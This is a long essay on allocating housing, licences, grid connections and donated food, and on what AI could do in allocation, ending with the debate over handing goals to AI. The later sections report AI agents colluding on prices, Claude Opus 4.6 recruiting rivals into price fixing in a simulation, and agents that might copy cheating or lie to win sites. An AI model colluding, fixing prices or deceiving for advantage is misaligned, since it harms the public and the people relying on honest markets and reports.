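When applicants cannot choose a development, the value of each home to its tenant, measured in cash, falls by more than 30%, but the homes go to poorer people. About half of applicants would rather live in any of the developments than stay where they are, and they are much poorer on average than the rest. Another 15% would accept at most three developments. If the authority offers a random flat, choosier applicants tend to refuse it and drop out, which leaves more flats for people who will take anything. *Design of Lotteries and Waitlists for Affordable Housing Allocation* (Arnosti and Shi, 2017) shows that some conflict between good matches and reaching the neediest is unavoidable when many applicants have low need.

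An authority can reach poor applicants more directly by moving them up the list. In the simulations, this redistributes housing with little effect on how well tenants and homes match. Waldinger concludes that also removing applicants' choice makes sense only if a society cares very strongly about redistribution. Los Angeles gives applicants no choice and favours those with higher incomes. In Cambridge, at least, some other rule would be better than the Los Angeles one, no matter how much people cared about the poor.

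These are simulations, not records of what happened when a city changed its rules. They also assume that nobody would earn less or hide income to move up the list.

### Lotteries for mobile-phone licences

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses most of the American radio spectrum, first tried to award mobile-phone licences on merit, holding hearings to compare applicants' plans. *Cellular licenses*, Gregson's history for the trade press, describes applications that filled five thick binders and broke the FCC's shelves. By some accounts, the FCC chose the winner of a city's licence on the basis of a single antenna site.

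In 1984 the FCC decided to use lotteries outside the 30 largest markets. One early round attracted more than 5,100 applications, and one in 1986 attracted more than 37,000. Firms copied finished applications for thousands of clients. Applicants formed coalitions in which the winner would keep a majority stake and give the others small stakes. The winners included a plumber and a welder with no intention of building a phone network. In a 1985 letter, the FCC's chairman complained that many applicants "viewed this lottery as a sweepstakes".

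Lottery winners could sell their licences. *Where Do We Go From Here?*, a 1997 study for the US Congress by Bazelon, Beider and Moore, reports that some made tens of millions of dollars and that the lotteries relied entirely on resale to get licences to firms that would use them. In a passage quoted by Penn State, the economist Paul Milgrom blamed the lotteries for breaking the industry into small local pieces and delaying nationwide service. Phone companies corrected the ownership much faster than Georgia's farmers did after the state's land lotteries, though it took some time and legal work.

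The FCC began auctioning spectrum licences in 1994. According to the FCC, awarding a licence took 720 days on average by hearing, 412 by lottery and 233 by auction. Firms could bid for many regions at once, so they could see whether they were likely to assemble a workable network before committing themselves. In one large auction, each of the three biggest winners gained enough licences to offer nationwide service when combined with those it already held.

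An auction also needs bidders who will have to pay. The FCC reserved one auction for small businesses and let them put down 10% and pay only interest for the next six years. Bids were far higher than expected, several winners then defaulted, and the second-largest winner filed for bankruptcy owing the government more than $1 billion. Some critics thought the easy terms let bidders gamble on rising prices with little to lose. AI entrepreneurs bidding with a state's money would also have little reason to be careful.

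Kwerel (2000), in *Spectrum Auctions Do Not Raise the Price of Wireless Services*, argues that a company charges what the market will bear whether or not it paid for its licence, because the opportunity cost of using the licence is the same either way. Kwerel is replying to people who defend free licences on the grounds that companies would otherwise pass the cost on to customers. Kwerel, who worked for the FCC, tested the argument in the 30 largest markets, where the first holders had received licences free through hearings or settlements. Average call prices were 12% lower in the three years after a licence's first sale than in the three years before. In markets without a sale, prices fell by 10% over comparable periods. From the year before a sale to the year after, prices fell by 5%, compared with 8% in markets without a sale.

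The analysis found no sign that companies charged more because they had paid for a licence, though it is preliminary and prices were changing for many other reasons. If the same is true of land, an authority that gives a robot factory a free site to make robots cheaper will mostly make the factory's owner richer.

### Queues for the electricity grid

American grid operators have traditionally handled requests to connect new power plants roughly in order of arrival. The operator studies what new equipment each project would need and what the developer must pay. A developer who doesn't know which location will be cheapest can apply at several, then withdraw from all but one. Each withdrawal can change the costs of projects later in the queue, so the operator may have to repeat its studies.

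At the end of 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory counted nearly 2,600 gigawatts of proposed generation and storage in these queues, about twice the capacity of all existing American power plants. Only about a fifth of the projects that had applied between 2000 and 2018 were running by then. The others included speculative applications and serious projects that ran out of money or couldn't get planning permission.

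Speculative requests are rational when a place in the queue is cheap. Suppose a request costs 10,000 and has a one-in-a-hundred chance of leading to a connection worth 5 million. The expected value is 50,000, so it is worth applying. If the developer also had to pay a 50,000 deposit that it lost on withdrawing, it would no longer be worth applying.

Federal regulators ordered changes along these lines in 2023. Operators must now study projects in groups, and developers must put down larger deposits, show that they control a site and pay penalties for some withdrawals. Data centres have created a similar problem on the demand side. A 2025 Texas law makes very large electricity users pay at least $100,000 for a study and disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state.

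These deposits discourage people who don't intend to build. They don't show which of two serious projects would gain more from the same connection, because everyone pays by the same formula and the earlier group still goes first.

### Food banks

The best evidence comes from Feeding America, a charity that distributes donated food to more than 200 regional food banks. It changed its rule for allocating the food while its purpose and members stayed much the same.

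Under the old rule, which Prendergast (2017) describes in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor*, the charity measured each food bank's need mainly by the number of poor people in its area. It offered each truckload to the food bank that had received the least relative to its need, and that food bank had four to six hours to answer. If it refused, the charity still counted the food as received.

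Measured in pounds, the queue matched food to need almost perfectly. A food bank with 1% more need received 1.01% more food. But the charity counted a pound of potatoes the same as a pound of pasta. It supplied only about a quarter of the food banks' food and knew little about the rest. It once offered potatoes to the Idaho food bank, which already had a warehouse full of them.

The charity formed a committee of food bank directors, staff and academics, including Prendergast, to find a better rule. One director told Prendergast, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank." The directors worried that a market would favour food banks in rich areas, which could raise more money. So the committee invented a token currency called shares and gave each food bank a budget based on need.

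Since 2005, food banks have used shares to make sealed bids for truckloads twice each working day. The highest bidder gets the load and gives up the shares it bid. Each night the charity redistributes the spent shares according to need, so if food banks spend 10,000 shares in a day, one with 2% of the total need receives 200. Small food banks can borrow shares, bid jointly, or ask the charity's staff to bid for them.

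A food bank can also bid a negative amount, receiving shares for taking a load nobody else wants. In *Choice by Design*, Altmann analyzes auctions between 2014 and 2017 and finds that about a third of loads went for zero or less. Under the old queue, every load counted as a benefit to whoever got it.

The bids revealed large differences that the old rule had ignored. Food banks paid as much for one pound of pasta as for 116 pounds of fresh produce, according to a draft of *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2016). Thirty percent of food banks took more than twice the weight of food that the old system would have given them, and another 25% took less than half. Food banks with plenty of local donations saved their shares for popular items, and others bought large amounts of cheap food.

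The published version of *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2022) estimates that this made the food worth 21% more, or $115 million a year. Getting food from closer by saved another $16 million. Small food banks received 72% more pounds per client than large ones, so the directors' main fear didn't come true. Donations also rose by more than 100 million pounds.

The charity had no comparison group, so the increase in donations may have had other causes, though the 2016 draft reports that much of it came within seven months of the change. Tokens probably didn't reward supply much directly. Food banks can sell their own surplus for shares, but these sales made up little of the increase. Faster auctions may have helped more, because they let the charity accept donors' food quickly.

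Altmann used a different method, estimating food banks' needs from their bids and then simulating the old queue. Switching from the queue to bidding was worth as much as having 32.7% more food. On average, 87.9% of food banks were better off, and none was clearly worse off. Under the queue, food banks were about three times as willing to accept whatever they were offered, because they didn't know when the next offer would come.

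Altmann also attributed 36% of the improvement to letting food banks show how strongly they wanted each load, and 48% to offering many loads at once, so that food banks could see what else was available before deciding. A charity that disliked prices could probably have achieved some of the second gain without them, by collecting every food bank's requests for the whole day's food before assigning any.

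Token prices allocate scarce goods but don't end the shortage. In late 2025, a food bank in Missouri won a truck of snacks for 3,000 shares, the tokens used for bidding, but lost a truck of baby formula, according to KBIA's *How Feeding America uses auctions to distribute donations to food banks* (2025). The formula went to New York for 40,000 shares, more than the Missouri food bank had in its account.

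The system also suits food better than it suits most land. Dozens of loads arrive each day, so a food bank that is outbid today can save its shares and try again tomorrow, but a family that is outbid for a house near the grandparents may not see another for ten years. Tokens seem better suited to things that become available often, such as campsites or weeks in a holiday house.

### Whether the rule contained a signal of opportunity cost

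The cases differ in whether anything told the people making decisions what others would give up.

| Rule | Signal of opportunity cost |
|---|---|
| Soviet land assignment | None until the late 1980s, then a formula without demand |
| New York rent control | A rent held too low to show it |
| Public housing without choice | None, apart from refusals |
| Public housing with choice | Longer waits for popular developments |
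| Licence lotteries | None in the draw, then resale prices |
| Grid queues | Deposits, which show only who is serious |
| Food banks before 2005 | None, apart from refusals |
| Food banks since 2005 | Bids in shares |

In both cases where researchers compared rules with and without a signal in the same organisation, the rules with a signal gave people things they valued more. The comparison between Moscow and Paris supports the same conclusion, but it is weaker evidence on its own because the two cities differ in many other ways.

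The signal of opportunity cost may not have to be a market price. Food banks did well with a currency that rich donors could not buy, and public housing applicants were better matched when they could choose how long to wait. The evidence against ignoring opportunity cost is strong, but the evidence against having an authority measure it without money is much weaker.

Which rules work better also depends on what counts as success. Feeding America's queue delivered equal pounds per poor person, and public housing without choice reaches poorer tenants. An authority that cared only about those aims would have reason to prefer the rules without a signal.

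### Dictatorship, priorities and bad data

Misallocation occurred under Moscow's dictatorship, but also in New York, which has elections, and at Feeding America, where the staff were trying to help and the food banks could complain directly. Dictatorship may still have made the damage worse in Moscow, because people who waited years for a flat on the edge of the city couldn't vote out the officials responsible.

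Soviet leaders also put heavy industry ahead of comfort, and might have given it a lot of land even if they had known exactly what the land was worth. That could explain why there were so many factories, but it doesn't explain well why old, half-used ones remained near the centre, with few jobs for the land they occupied. Even a planner who put industry first would have gained by moving these plants and putting the sites to better use.

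Moscow's density, which rose with distance from the centre, is weaker evidence than its factories that planners lacked the information to do better. According to the Marron Institute's *Alain Bertaud on Urban Utopia*, density followed the same pattern in Brasília, which an architect had laid out, and in Johannesburg under apartheid. Planners with very different ideas can produce this pattern, sometimes on purpose, as when apartheid officials forced Black residents to live far from the centre. The pattern shows only that planners overrode what residents wanted.

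Correct land prices alone would not have fixed Soviet building decisions, because other prices were wrong too. Energy cost a small fraction of its price abroad, which made distant suburbs look cheaper to heat and reach than they were. The state also didn't count interest on the money tied up in buildings.

Evidence from after communism helps somewhat to separate these causes. *Urban Land Misallocation and Markets in Russian Cities* (FREE Policy Briefs, 2015) compares parts of Russia that had all inherited Soviet cities but reformed land ownership differently, and finds that privatisation was an important factor in moving land to new uses. But privatisation gave factories both a price for their land and the right to keep the proceeds, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. A public owner that charged every factory a yearly rent might have had much the same effect.

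The lack of land prices and incentives was a bigger problem in Moscow than missing physical data. The city's planning offices kept detailed records of who used which land, and Bertaud and Renaud relied on records of this kind for their study. Officials could see that there was a factory 7 km from the centre, but they had no measure of what the site would be worth as homes or offices, and nobody who could move the factory stood to gain by doing so.

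Weak computers were not the main obstacle in most of these cases. Feeding America's old rule needed only a ranked list, so more computing power would not have changed how often it sent potatoes to Idaho. Better machines might have made the Soviet land-price formulas more detailed, but the formulas would still have left out demand.

### What better AI would have changed

AI would have helped Feeding America a great deal. It could have contacted every food bank in seconds, while the charity had time to try only about ten before it had to return a load to the donor. Cameras and sensors could also have tracked what each food bank had in stock. Altmann estimates that changes in these stocks account for 93% of the otherwise unexplained variation in food banks' bids. Altmann had to infer the stocks from the bids, but the estimate suggests that much of what the share prices revealed was what food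 banks already had in their warehouses. An AI with data on those stocks might therefore predict most of the bids and assign the food without an auction.

Public housing would be harder to allocate, because an AI can't learn what people want from a home by checking an inventory. It could interview every applicant and suggest developments they hadn't considered. It could also find chains of swaps among New York's tenants, so that a couple in a large flat and a family in a small one could both move. But a tenant who pays far less than the market rent for three bedrooms may have no reason to move to a one-bedroom flat, even if the AI finds a family that needs the space. Somebody would have to charge the tenant for the extra rooms or pay them to leave.

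In the licence lotteries, AI could have spotted copied applications and hidden coalitions, but applicants could also have used it to enter more often. A grid operator could use AI to finish its studies faster, but developers could use it to send more requests. How many of those requests were serious would still depend on the cost of holding a place in the queue.

AI would have helped Moscow least, because the building firms were already fairly good at what the state asked of them, which was to build the most floor space for the least money. A more capable planner with the same target would have built the same towers at the edge of the city sooner.

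## What AI systems can be trusted to do in allocation

An AI that estimates what building sites are worth can do much less harm than one that decides what a city's land should be used for. An AI might also bid for land on someone's behalf, design the rules for sharing it, or decide who gets a particular plot. As people hand over more of these jobs, mistakes do more harm and are usually harder to notice.

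| The AI's job | What a mistake costs | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Valuing sites and forecasting demand | A wrong tax bill, or a road in the wrong place | Overcharged owners, and anyone who compares the values with later sales |
| Bidding for a person | A bad price, or a lost home | The person, if they know what a better agent would have got |
| Designing the rules | Losses for everyone who lives under them | Researchers who compare them with other rules |
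| Deciding who gets each plot | Years in the wrong home, or without one | The applicant who lost, if the AI gives reasons |
| Choosing the goals | Land put to the wrong purposes everywhere | The people who lose, though they may have nobody to complain to |

### Valuing sites and forecasting demand

Valuations are easy to check wherever land is sold. If a model values a plot at 300,000 and it sells a month later for 200,000, the error is obvious. A public landowner that never sells could auction a few randomly chosen leases each year and compare the bids with the model's figures.

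Complaints are a less reliable check, because only the owners of overvalued land have a reason to appeal. Suppose 100 plots each earn a rent of 1,000 a year, and a model values half of them at 1,100 and half at 900, so its average is right. If the owners of the overvalued plots all appeal and win, the total valuation falls from 100,000 to 95,000, and a model trained on the corrected figures will undervalue land.

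Owners can also feed the model false information. A company with 200 plots in a district could sell three of them to its own subsidiary at half price. The company loses nothing because it owns the buyer, but the sales lower the estimated value of the other 197. One defence is to let anyone buy at the price a seller reports, much as in Posner and Weyl's tax.

Errors in forecasts take longer to appear, and some never do. If a model predicts that few people will want to live in a district, the city may not build a school there, and then few people will want to live there. The forecast looks correct, and nobody can observe what would have happened if the city had built the school.

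### Bidding on someone's behalf

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere simulated a market in which AI agents representing customers bought from AI agents representing businesses. The best models came close to the ideal result when the search tool showed them the right businesses, but did much worse as the number of options grew. Every model tended to take the first acceptable offer, so a business gained 10 to 30 times as much from answering quickly as from making a better offer.

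In Anthropic's *Project Vend* in 2025, an agent built on the company's Claude model ran a small, real shop in its office for about a month. Staff talked the agent into giving discounts, it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and the shop lost money. The shop did better later that year with newer models, so such simple incompetence is probably temporary.

Differences in negotiating skill between agents may last longer. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had language models negotiate as buyers and sellers of consumer goods, and some got much better deals for their users than others. Suppose an owner would sell a home for anything over 80 and a buyer would pay up to 120. Two equally good agents might settle on 100, but if the seller had the better agent, the price might be 110. The buyer sees only the final price and cannot know that a more expensive agent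 would have saved 10.

An authority can choose rules that make bargaining skill matter less. For example, if it charges the winner of an auction the second-highest bid, a cheap agent that understands its client does as well as an expensive one.

That protection disappears if the agents collude. If the agents bidding for the harbour hectare agree that only the factory's agent will make a serious bid, the factory's operator gets the site for nothing instead of 40 and can share the savings with the other bidders. The right user still gets the site, but the public loses the rent. Anyone who relied on the price would also think harbour land was free and have no reason to use less of it. A minimum price limits the damage, but somebody has to know what the minimum should be.

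AI agents can collude on prices without being told to. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level, and seemingly harmless changes to the instructions affected how far they rose. The results extended to auctions. In early 2026, the testing company Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had recruited its rivals into fixing prices while running one of several competing vending machines in a simulation.

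Cheating could also spread between agents. An agent that sees a rival win a site by lying may conclude that lying works, or that its own client will lose out unless it lies too.

An authority that tested bidding agents one at a time before approving them would miss cheating that spreads by copying. Suppose only four of 200 agents cheat when tested alone. An auctioneer might catch all four, but if half the others copied them once the bidding started, about a hundred agents would be cheating.

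### Designing the rules

Letting an AI design an allocation rule is safer than it sounds, because the AI doesn't have to run the rule, and people can read it, test it and reject it.

Most of the experiments use *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries many actions and gradually favours those that earn a higher score. An early example is *The AI Economist* (2021), by Zheng and colleagues, in which simulated workers learned to earn a living while a simulated planner learned to tax them. Each side's best choice depended on what the other was doing, so training was unstable. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the researchers dealt with this partly by letting the workers practise under random taxes before the planner joined in.

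In a simple economy where economists have a formula for the best tax, the planner found nearly the same tax. In more complex economies, it achieved a better combination of equality and productivity than the standard tax schedules, even though the workers had learned to game the taxes.

The *Survey* adds that the planner's advantage depends on how the researchers scored welfare, and on people not responding in ways that the simulation left out. For example, a rule for allocating land might give each household an equal budget of tokens. If the simulated households can't split up, the rule may look excellent, even though real couples could register as two households and collect twice as many tokens.

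DeepMind's *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022) trained an AI to design a rule that people would vote for, using human players and real money. Players started with unequal wealth and paid into a common fund, and the rule determined how to share the proceeds. The AI's rule partly offset the initial inequality and penalised players who contributed little. It won a majority of votes against rules designed by human players and against several standard ones.

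Votes are a better target than a score researchers made up, but they are still only a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people care about. If 60 of a town's 100 households want to turn the other 40 households' gardens into a car park, a rule that does so wins the vote.

### The shared-pool experiment

Members of the same team later studied a resource that can run out. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), an AI managed a pool that four people shared. According to the study's 2024 preprint, the pool starts full at 200 units. In each round the manager hands out units, and each player decides how many to keep as earnings and how many to return. Returned units grow by 40%. If the manager hands out the whole pool, players have to return about 71% of it to keep the pool full, but each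 would earn more that round by returning nothing.

The researchers compared the AI with a family of simple rules. If the pool holds R units, a player receives

w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × (the player's share of all units returned last round)

When w = 1, every player gets the same number of units, and when w = 0, each player gets units in proportion to what they returned in the last round. If four players share a pool of 200 units and one of them returned 60% of the last round's total, that player gets 50 under the equal rule, 120 under the proportional rule and 85 under an even mixture of the two.

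Before training the AI, the researchers built virtual players that imitated how people had behaved in several hundred earlier games. The AI learned to manage the pool by playing with these, and its score was the players' total earnings. Then 160 new groups of people played for 40 rounds, 40 groups under each rule:

| Rule | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that lasted with all four players still receiving units |
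|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% |
| Even mixture | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% |
| AI manager | 65% | More than a third |

Under the equal rule, people kept too much and the pool collapsed. Under the proportional rule, anyone who once returned nothing received nothing from then on, which often left only one player. The AI's groups earned more than groups under either rule, and their earnings were more equal than under the proportional rule. The AI punished players who returned nothing without shutting them out for good, typically by giving them no units for one to five rounds and then making a generous offer to bring them back. It also shared more equally when the pool was full and became stricter when the pool ran low.

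The researchers then wrote a simple rule that copied the second of these habits. It uses the formula above, but w depends on how full the pool is:

w = (R/200)<sup>22</sup>

When the pool is full, everyone gets the same number of units. The weight on equal shares, w, falls to about 0.32 when the pool is 95% full and about 0.10 when it is 90% full, where people get units almost entirely in proportion to what they returned. In a new experiment, groups under this rule earned about as much as groups whose units the AI allocated, and shared the earnings more equally.

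Groups under a retrained AI later earned somewhat more than groups under the simple rule, but with more inequality, as one might expect since the AI was scored on total earnings. The players still said they would rather play under the simple rule again, and they found it fairer and easier to understand.

This result matters more for land than the AI's high score does, because people turned the AI's discovery into a rule that takes one line of arithmetic. Anyone could then check whether the manager was following the rule, so nobody needed to trust the AI.

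### From small games to land

The game resembles a fishery or a shared pasture more than a building site, because its central problem is persuading people to put something back, whereas a bare site remains even if nobody does.

Mistakes in the game also do little harm. A player who gets nothing for five rounds loses a little money in an experiment that lasts about half an hour. If each round were a year, a family would have no land for five years. If each round were a 50-year lease, 40 rounds would take 2,000 years, so a planner couldn't learn from one city by trial and error. It could learn from many cities at once, but only if they were similar enough to compare. People would also have to live with the trials that failed.

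The virtual players predicted real behaviour very well, even under the new rule, which was not in their training data. That is encouraging, but the researchers could watch hundreds of groups play the same short game for modest pay, and there is no comparable data on how a city would share out its land after AGI. The stakes would also be much higher, and people would have their own AIs to look for loopholes.

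To test whether experience undermines the AI's rule, Koster and colleagues had groups play three games in a row. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under the AI's rule and fell under the proportional rule. So people didn't quickly learn to exploit the AI. But they couldn't talk to each other, make side deals or get help from a machine.

Allocating land is also complicated because what one holder does affects the plots nearby. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) partly models this by putting players on a network, where each player both receives resources and acts as a local pool for others.

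An authority could move from testing allocation rules in games to using them on land by starting with things it allocates often, such as campsites, market stalls and one-season grazing rights. If a rule works there for several years, the authority could try it on short leases, and only after that on homes. The authority would still learn little from these trials about how the rule handles rare events, such as a new industry suddenly seeking half the land in a region.

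### Deciding cases, with a right of appeal

Some allocation decisions don't fit a formula, such as when two families both need the last ground-floor home near a hospital for reasons that no points system anticipated. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued for using AI in such decisions in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Laws have to use vague terms, and the people who interpret them can be biased or arbitrary. Amodei wrote that AI is the first technology that can make "broad, fuzzy judgements in a repeatable and mechanical way". He thought AI could work alongside judges, and did not propose replacing them.

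Because an AI's decisions are repeatable, an auditor can give it the same application 1,000 times, changing only the applicant's name, and count how often the decision changes. This wouldn't work with a housing officer, who would remember the file. But repeatability also makes mistakes worse. If every office uses the same AI and it undervalues the needs of carers, every carer who applies is disadvantaged, whereas if one housing officer in a hundred makes that mistake, most carers will be assessed by someone else.

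A right of appeal to a human could catch some of these errors. If an authority decides a million applications a year and gets 1% of them wrong, it makes 10,000 errors. Suppose half of the people it wronged appeal, along with 40,000 people whom it treated correctly. Reviewers then see 45,000 cases, of which only one in nine is a real mistake. A reviewer who always sides with the AI will be right eight times out of nine, so a busy one may stop reading closely. The authority could test for this by adding cases it knows the AI got wrong and checking how many the reviewers catch.

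If a home is given to the wrong family and they have already moved in, correcting the mistake means evicting people who did nothing wrong. AI could make the first decision in seconds, so the authority would have time to wait a month for appeals before handing over the keys.

Appeals also depend on people knowing that they lost out. A family that never heard about the home won't complain, and neither will 10,000 residents who each lose a few minutes of daylight to a badly placed tower. Independent auditors would have to look for such losses, preferably using AI systems other than the one that made the decisions.

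### Choosing the goals

In all of these jobs, people still decide what the land is for. In his essay, Amodei also imagines an economy in which they might not. He writes that in the long run AI will do nearly everything so cheaply that today's economic system will no longer make sense. He suggests several possible replacements, including a large basic income and a capitalist economy of AI systems that would give resources to people according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans". He adds that the AIs' judgment would ultimately derive from human values, that all of his suggestions have many possible problems, and that nobody can know whether they make sense without a lot of experiment.

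The passage became controversial two years later, during a wider argument about *handoverism*. Parekh (2026), in *AI: ‘Handoverism’. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?*, uses the essayist Scott Alexander's distinction between successionists and handoverists. *Successionists* think AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth, even at humans' expense. *Handoverists* put human interests first but think giving trustworthy AIs control may serve those interests best. Later in the series, Parekh says the venture capitalist Bill Gurley had pointed to Amodei's passage, and calls the idea handoverism "applied to your paycheck".

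*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 25 November, cited the passage as evidence of a view that its sources called common inside Anthropic. Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report.

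Commentators disagree about how to interpret Amodei's reply. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that it did not address his earlier remarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds it consistent with what Amodei has always said publicly. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover.

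Amodei offers the passage as one speculation among several, so it is weak evidence of what he wants. But under his own distinction between governing and completing a task, deciding which people deserve resources is much closer to governing. The economy he imagined would be consistent with his 2026 position only if people could see the AIs' criteria and vote to change them.

Supporters of handing allocation decisions to AI often compare them to driving. As Mills describes the argument, once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer, it makes sense for people to drive much less, and it becomes irrational or even unethical to refuse to let AI take over other decisions that it makes better. An AI allocator has no relatives to favour and no election to win. It can hear from every resident and treat cases consistently. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To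 Morally Reflective AIs* that AIs should make most high-stakes decisions once they are aligned, coherent, well tested and able to change their values as they reflect.

The comparison with driving fails because people disagree about the goals of allocation. Almost everybody agrees that fewer deaths on the road are better, so statistics can show whether a machine drives well. No similar statistic can show whether a clinic, a wood or 40 homes is the right use of a site. The passenger in a self-driving car also still chooses the destination.

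An impartial AI still has to decide whether to favour large families, long-standing residents or people in pain, because it could treat households consistently under any of these priorities. If the AI's values also change as it reflects, a family with a 50-year lease can't know what they will have to do in ten years to keep their home.

People would also change their behavior to match what the AI rewards. Where housing is allocated by points for need, applicants already have a reason to stay in overcrowded homes. If AIs rewarded kindness or artistic effort, people would have a reason to put on a show of them, and it would be harder to tell who was sincere. Players in Koster's experiments preferred a rule they understood, and people who had to guess what an AI valued would understand very little about its rule.

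Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, raises the more basic objection that any person or society is a coalition of conflicting wills, so no single set of goals could represent everyone. Zhou concludes that a permanent settlement would create permanent losers, who would be right to reject it. The argument applies particularly well to land, since two people can't both have the last plot on the shore. Under an elected government, those who lose can try to win the next election. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, complains that even optimistic visions of the future leave little room for people to determine their own lives.

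Mowshowitz replies to the critics that every alternative to handing control to AI is worse or would soon collapse, except not building superintelligent AI at all. He may be right about who controls the most powerful AI systems, and his argument bears on whether people could keep any political power once machines did all the work. It is less convincing about land, because people could set the goals by vote and let AI do the valuing, the bidding and most of the paperwork. They would lose some efficiency whenever they chose badly, but they could notice and change their minds.

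If a single AI chose the goals for all land, people would also lose the protection of being able to leave a bad landlord or council. A family that dislikes how its town shares out homes can now move to a town that does it differently. If the same AI decided for every town, the family would face the same judgment wherever it went, and it couldn't start its own town unless the AI granted it a site.

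## Who would have the authority to allocate, and the power to enforce it

Suppose a land authority awards the harbour hectare to the factory's operator, but the warehouse operator who already occupies it refuses to leave. The factory's operator can't use the land until somebody moves the warehouse, whether the authority chose the winner by auction, by lottery or with a very good AI.

Four kinds of holder could have this authority after AGI, and several of them may share it over the same site.

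| Holder | How it enforces decisions | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Private owners | Courts order intruders out and police remove them | Very rich owners acquire enough force to ignore the courts |
| National regulators | Permits, fines and police | They start to serve the companies they regulate |
| The users of a resource | Users watch and fine one another | Outsiders with more power take the resource |
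| International bodies | Member states discipline their own companies | A powerful state stays out |

Private owners and regulators both rely on people to carry out their orders. A bailiff who thinks an eviction is unjust can refuse, and a government that orders thousands of evictions has to worry that its police won't obey. If robots do the work, that check disappears unless someone designs a replacement.

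### Users who govern themselves

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied groups that had shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation canals for generations, mostly without a private owner or a state regulator in charge. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom listed eight conditions that the lasting ones tended to meet:

- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and people's duties are in proportion to what they get.
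- Most users can take part in changing the rules.
- The people who check for cheating are users or answer to them.
- Penalties start small and rise for repeat offenders.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- The government lets the group make its own rules.
- Large systems are built up from smaller groups.

Törbel, a village in the Swiss Alps, has had written rules for its shared summer pasture since 1483. Under a rule from 1517, villagers could send only as many cows to the pasture as they could feed over the winter. A local official fined anyone who sent more. The official kept half of each fine and so had a reason to count the cows. For timber, households cut the marked trees together, stacked the logs in roughly equal piles and drew lots for the piles. Villagers owned their gardens and grain fields privately, but an outsider who bought land in Törbel gained no right to the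 pasture.

AI could do the counting with almost no human work, but the winter rule would be hard to keep. The rule worked because hay was scarce and took a lot of work to make, which kept each family's herd in proportion to its farm. A household with robots and cheap imported feed could keep a thousand cows through the winter. The village would then have to agree on a number of cows for each household, which is harder than agreeing to go by what is in the barn.

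Ostrom's cases were also fairly small, affecting between 50 and 15,000 people, and they depended on a government that left them alone. Villagers who can fine a neighbour can't do much about a mining company that has the government's permission or is strong enough to operate without it.

### Capture of the office that assigns land

A regulator is *captured* when it serves the companies it regulates at the public's expense. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally get the regulation they want. Suppose a permit is worth 100 million to one company and costs each of a million residents 200. The residents lose twice as much in total, but the company will pay lawyers for years to get the permit, while few residents would spend a week of evenings opposing it to save 200.

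AI agents could make this contest more equal, since a resident's agent could read the application and object to it for almost nothing. But the company could also use agents to invent large numbers of supporters.

The rewards for capturing a land office would probably grow after AGI, because land would be one of the few things that rich people couldn't get by building more robots. Concentrated ownership would also leave the office dealing with a few very powerful applicants. Trammell and Patel expect highly concentrated ownership of capital to bring political and military power with it, although they point out that the two firms that grow 60–80% of America's carrots haven't gained military power by doing so.

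Scarcity prices help to limit capture, apart from any effect on efficiency. If the office gives the harbour hectare away, a favourable decision is worth the full 50 a year to the factory's operator, who might spend nearly that much on bribes, donations or jobs for retired officials. If the office charges the second-highest bid of 40, a favourable decision is worth only 10. An official could still cheat by writing auction rules that exclude the developer of the flats, which would lower the price to the warehouse operator's bid of 30. But the factory's operator would then gain only 20, compared with 50 from a free site, and the developer would have good reason to complain.

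Splitting up the office's powers also helps. Under Cockshott and Cottrell's plan, for example, the body that sets rents doesn't keep the money. But giving several offices the same power can make matters worse, because a company can apply to whichever one is most likely to favor it.

### Whether anyone would honour the claims of people they don't need

Governments have had practical reasons to look after their people, who pay taxes on their wages, staff government offices and fight in the army. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that AGI would remove these reasons and leave states and companies with no incentive to care about ordinary people. They compare this with resource-rich countries whose governments neglect their citizens because their revenue comes from oil or minerals instead of taxes on work.

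*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that any person or AI tries to seize power. Economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to function. As organisations replace people with AI, through decisions that each make sense on their own, that need weakens. People who have lost economic influence may then find it harder to protect themselves through politics, because the state also depends on them less.

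The comparison with oil states raises a difficulty for proposals to share land rent. A government that depended on a land tax would, much like an oil state, get its money from a resource it controls, and its citizens couldn't cut off that money by refusing to work.

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, think pessimists may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labour isn't considered very valuable, including the destitute, the disabled and especially the elderly. If one rich person cheats on their taxes, the others in effect organise against the cheat, because their taxes fund the courts that enforce payment. They keep paying because the courts would pursue them too.

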